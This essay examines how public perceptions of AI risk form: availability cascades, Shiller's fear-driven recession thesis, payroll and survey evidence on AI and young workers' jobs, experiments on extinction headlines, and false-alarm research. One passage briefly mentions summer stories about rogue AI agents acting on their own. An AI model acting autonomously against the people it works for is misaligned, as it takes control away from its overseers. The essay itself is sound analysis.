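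Successful precautions also remove the evidence that they were needed. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong that day. Some people concluded that consultants had invented the danger, while others concluded that the repairs had worked.

Experts have estimated the risk of events that have never happened, but they disagree. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median subject expert put it at 3%. Neither group has a track record of forecasting human extinction, and many people who study AI risk chose the subject because they already thought AI was dangerous.

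*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) judges perceptions of risk by whether they are consistent. It points out that the public may demand tight rules for one risk while accepting as part of normal life another that experts consider equivalent. Nuclear power was widely accepted in France but aroused considerable fear in the United States, although the physics is the same in both. This difference suggests that something besides evidence shapes public opinion, but it cannot show which country is wrong. With AI, the result also depends on which technology it is compared with. Someone who compares it with electricity will find the public too anxious, while someone who compares it with nuclear weapons may find the public too calm.

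Laypeople judge a risk by its odds, and also by whether they chose it, whether they can control it and whether anyone understands how it works. A person who drives every day but worries more about AI than about driving may be objecting to a danger that other people chose for them.

### How talk makes a risk seem likelier

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a mental shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, many people using this shortcut reinforce each other's worry. Each expression of worry gives others one more example to remember, so the risk seems more likely to them and they express worry too.

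Kuran and Sunstein give two reasons why people go along with others' beliefs. Some people know little about the subject and reasonably learn from what others appear to believe. Others go along in public to protect their reputations. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a buried chemical dump. If two residents say the dump is dangerous, a third who has doubts may agree with them so as not to seem callous. A newcomer who then hears three alarmed neighbours and no dissent may conclude that they can't all be wrong.

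Newcomers mistakenly count every endorsement of a claim as separate evidence. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and would double the odds on hearing one well-informed person endorse it. Five independent endorsements would raise the chance to 78%. If all five people got their view from the same post, their endorsements should count as one and raise the chance to only 18%.

Kuran and Sunstein think a cascade can help, because a campaign that sets out to start one can overcome public indifference to a neglected problem. A cascade can also produce false calm. In one of their illustrations, people who are privately worried pretend not to be because a powerful newspaper columnist has called the worry foolish.

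Opinion about AI fits a cascade only in part. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026. A cascade could explain this jump and plateau, but so could the release of ChatGPT. After 2023, people talked about AI more and more, and fear about jobs kept rising, but there was no lasting rise in general concern.

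### Could fear of AI cause a recession?

In a New York Times essay of 22 June 2026, republished in The Salt Lake Tribune as *We have to stop freaking out about A.I* (2026), Robert Shiller accepts that AI could lower employment. But he worries less about the technology than about frightened households giving up plans such as buying a bigger house, because "fear can actually help birth the reality".

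Shiller's historical evidence is uneven. For the Great Depression, he relies on the economist Christina Romer, who argued that the 1929 crash hurt the economy by making people unsure of their future incomes, so they stopped spending. Only about 2% of American households owned shares. Romer's account supports the idea that uncertainty can deepen a slump, but in this case the uncertainty followed a financial crash. Shiller adds that fear of machines also contributed, but he doesn't measure its effect.

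The "Automation Recession" of 1957–58 supports his argument less than it seems to. Journalists chose the name because orders for manufacturing equipment were falling while interest in automated machinery was growing. Later accounts treat the downturn as an ordinary cyclical dip. In the essay's account, people blamed machines for a recession that machines had not caused, which is different from fear of machines bringing on a recession.

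Shiller's best evidence is a recent paper on Franklin Roosevelt's radio address of April 1935. Spending rose significantly in cities with more exposure to the broadcast. That suggests words can change what people buy, although listeners may have been responding to the government programmes Roosevelt described.

Fear of AI can cause a recession through household spending only if people fear for their own incomes. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. But only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21%, and 10% were very concerned.

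Consumer spending is about two-thirds of American output. If the worried 30% account for 30% of that spending and all cut back by 2%, output would fall by roughly 0.4% before any knock-on effects. That is well below a normal year's growth, so it would not by itself cause a recession. A 10% cut would reduce output by about 2% and would probably cause one.

Shiller has warned of this before. In June 2022 he put the odds of a recession within a few years at 50% and spoke of a self-fulfilling prophecy (Daniel 2022, *Famed economist Robert Shiller says there is a 'good chance'*). The University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment fell to a record low that month, but households kept spending and the economy grew in 2023 and 2024. This shows that people can tell pollsters they are gloomy and keep buying, though one miss does not refute a 50% forecast. The record lows in consumer sentiment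 cited in the 2026 essay are therefore weak evidence of a coming downturn.

Five months after the essay, the economy was sluggish. Gould reports in *A weakening labor market*, for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, that the United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026 and that unemployment was 4.0%. That loss is far smaller than the monthly survey's margin of error. But wage growth was slowing and the government had revised earlier job figures downwards, so whether Shiller was right to worry remains an open question.

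### What has AI done to jobs so far?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of harm. It uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, and sorts occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. The table shows how employment changed between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026.

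| Workers | Change in employment |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the sample | About +6% |
| Everyone in the most exposed fifth of occupations | About +4% |
| Aged 22–25, in the two most exposed fifths | About −11% |
| Aged 22–25, in the three least exposed fifths | About +10% |

The paper's main figure, a 19% gap for young workers, comes from the last two rows. If exposed young workers had kept pace with the others, their employment would have risen to 110% of its starting level. Instead it fell to 89%, which is 19% below 110%. The gap was 15% in the data to July 2025. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, and it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work for them. Employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use AI to help them work. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

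Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused these facts. Some of the divergence between the two kinds of occupation began before ChatGPT. The gap is smaller when they control for education, and in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) rejected the idea that an earlier version of the finding was an early sign of AI's effects. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates, a rival explanation, had peaked.

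Other studies mostly find less effect on jobs. Roytburg (2026), in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling*, reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no significant change since late 2022 in the mix of occupations most exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests a worry raised by Larry Fink, who runs the investment company BlackRock, that the year's graduates could face the highest unemployment in years. It finds that unemployment among recent graduates from June to August 2026 did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly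 either.

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that French employers had cut permanent hiring of young people more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring there had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. These results can all be true, because a young person who can't find a job in software may take one elsewhere and never appear in the unemployment figures.

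The think tank Brookings calls the evidence inconclusive and considers claims of harm to particular groups premature. Its caution about the cause is fair, but it is a little too cautious about young workers, since the French and American payroll data agree.

The harm measured so far therefore does not show that the 70% are wrong, because they were predicting the future. But it may help explain where their fear comes from. In the Quinnipiac survey, 81% of the youngest adults expected fewer jobs, and theirs is the only age group with a measurable decline. But blue-collar workers were about as pessimistic as white-collar workers (73% and 71%), although language models affect office work far more. Either blue-collar workers were predicting other people's losses, or many of them were responding to a general story about AI.

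### Do warnings about jobs help people prepare?

Fear of AI could also reduce employment by making employers hire less. A manager who reads that AI will soon do a junior analyst's work can leave the post empty for a year before testing whether AI can do the work, and the company may lose little by it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention anticipation as one reason it is difficult to compare companies that adopt AI with those that don't, so some of the 19% gap may come from managers' expectations of AI rather than its effects. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment, but expectations alone could produce the same pattern. Reduced hiring is a more plausible mechanism for Shiller's theory than reduced household spending, because a company risks less by delaying a hire than a family does by giving up a house.

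The usual reply to Shiller is that early warnings let people prepare, but whether they do depends on how precise the warnings are. Roytburg notes that Dario Amodei has said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expected most white-collar work to be automated within 12 to 18 months. Both have since moved their dates back. A student can do little with either forecast except avoid office work. The payroll study is more useful to a student because it separates jobs in which AI does the work from jobs in which AI helps people do it.

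Menon and Zhang's experiment gives little support to the reply that such stories lead people to prepare, since telling people that AI would soon replace workers did not make them more interested in retraining. Some preparation also causes the problem it is meant to prevent. A household that saves more is safer, but if millions do so at once, shops close. Governments can prepare without that side effect, for example by improving unemployment benefits, which keep people spending when they lose their jobs.

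Shiller asks the leaders of AI companies to stop promoting frightening narratives, which he thinks help them sell their products. This is good advice if they don't believe their own forecasts, but if they do, their silence would leave employees and governments knowing less than the companies. Asking them to specify when they expect the change, which kinds of job it would affect and what evidence they have would reduce needless fear without withholding information.

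### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Critics such as Natasha Lennard argue that talk of apocalypse distracts people from what AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick the analysis that suited them after seeing the results. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read about benefits.

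The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. People worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whatever they read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that the public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'". Arvind Narayanan, who had believed that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, welcomed the paper and said publicly that he had been wrong.

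The experiments show convincingly that the headlines did not reduce readers' concern about present harms, since that concern was high at the start and had plenty of room to fall. But they measured individual opinion after people read a few headlines. A legislative committee has limited hearing time, so an hour on superintelligence leaves less for welfare algorithms. Narayanan separates public distraction from political distraction and thinks neither has happened, because campaigners on both sides have benefited from each other's work. His evidence on politics is a handful of cases, starting with Biden's executive order.

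The experiments also don't show whether the extra concern was distorted. A headline that merely describes a disaster, giving readers an example to remember, could raise concern as much as one that reports a scientist's warning, which gives them some evidence.

The largest recent figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey under the same title, released on 30 September. It found that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The question is about a possibility, and people can be concerned about an event they consider unlikely. Most homeowners insure against fire although the yearly chance of one is well below 1%. So the respondents' concern would not be unreasonable even if the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate were correct.

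The survey came three weeks after the Coxon post, but Quinnipiac gives no earlier result for the same question to compare it with. On a question it did repeat, 53% said AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, compared with 55% in March. When people had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Even if the summer's stories about rogue agents distorted the public's view, those agents were not its main worry.

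*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll by the magazine The Argument in which 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, only about 2% did both. Roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore named AI, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding could account for the difference. Expecting extinction seems to have almost no effect on what these voters want politicians to work on.

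People described in the headline as not caring may think that politicians can't help, or that their rent is more urgent. Or they may recognise a familiar story, as some respondents in the Swedish survey may have done. In that case, stories may distort survey answers more than they distort decisions.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

If AI warnings keep failing to come true, people may ignore one that matters. Most research on this "cry wolf" effect is about weather warnings, and its results are mixed.

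In 1996 two hurricanes threatened South Carolina within two months, and both came ashore in North Carolina. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked South Carolina residents about their decisions and found that the earlier false alarm did little to discourage people from evacuating. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, however, found clear harm from false tornado alarms when they compared parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between places), a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people than they would otherwise have expected.

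The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn studied how false alarms affect decisions in a laboratory experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a program that sometimes gave false alarms. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Giving people the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

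A warning can be justified even if the disaster never comes. Suppose leaving home before a storm costs a household $500, and staying when the storm hits costs $10,000. The household should leave whenever the chance of a hit is above 5%. If it leaves each time the chance is 6%, about 19 trips in 20 will prove unnecessary, though every decision was right. This arithmetic is less helpful when the possible loss is human extinction, because it then seems to justify any precaution against any chance, however small. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) objects to this reasoning because every step, including inaction, creates a risk. Pausing AI could delay new medicines, for example, so the calculation should include the harm a pause might do.

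The weather research applies to AI only loosely. A tornado warning covers a named place for less than an hour, and everyone soon knows whether the tornado came. Many AI warnings have no date, and the 2023 statement on extinction gave none, so nobody can count it as a false alarm yet. One of the clearer cases is from February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Sceptics still cite the episode when a company restricts a new model.

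Weather warnings come from one official service, which can build or lose a reputation, while AI warnings come from companies, campaigners, researchers and former employees. If listeners treat all of these as a single source, Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken prediction about radiologists could make them doubt someone else's warning about encryption.

Americans do not seem to have tired of warnings about AI so far. Pew found the same share more concerned than excited about AI in 2026 as in 2023. But the survey question measures only concern, while a study of weather warnings can check whether people took shelter. Few voters make AI a priority, which could mean that the public has heard too many alarms or that it never expected to act on them.

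### Dismissing a real risk as marketing

People can also make the opposite error and ignore a real danger because the person warning them has something to sell. Specialists who called the encryption episode a fuss over nothing made a version of this mistake. Social pressure can spread this error just as it can spread alarm. If colleagues laugh at anyone who believes company press releases, an engineer who suspects a warning is sound may keep quiet, and others then hear only from those who dismiss it.

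When a company benefits from warning that its AI is dangerous, the warning is weaker evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. They also think the company would announce a danger 90% of the time if there were one, and 60% of the time if there weren't, because alarm attracts investors. The announcement is then 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the chance from 10% to about 14%. If the company would be equally likely to make the announcement either way, the chance stays at 10%.

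People who say "it's only marketing" therefore have good reason to ignore the announcement, but no reason to lower their original estimate of the risk. Quinnipiac found in September that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so most people now have grounds to discount such warnings heavily. They need evidence from someone else, and in December almost the only people who could provide it were the officials who had seen the companies' private findings on encryption.
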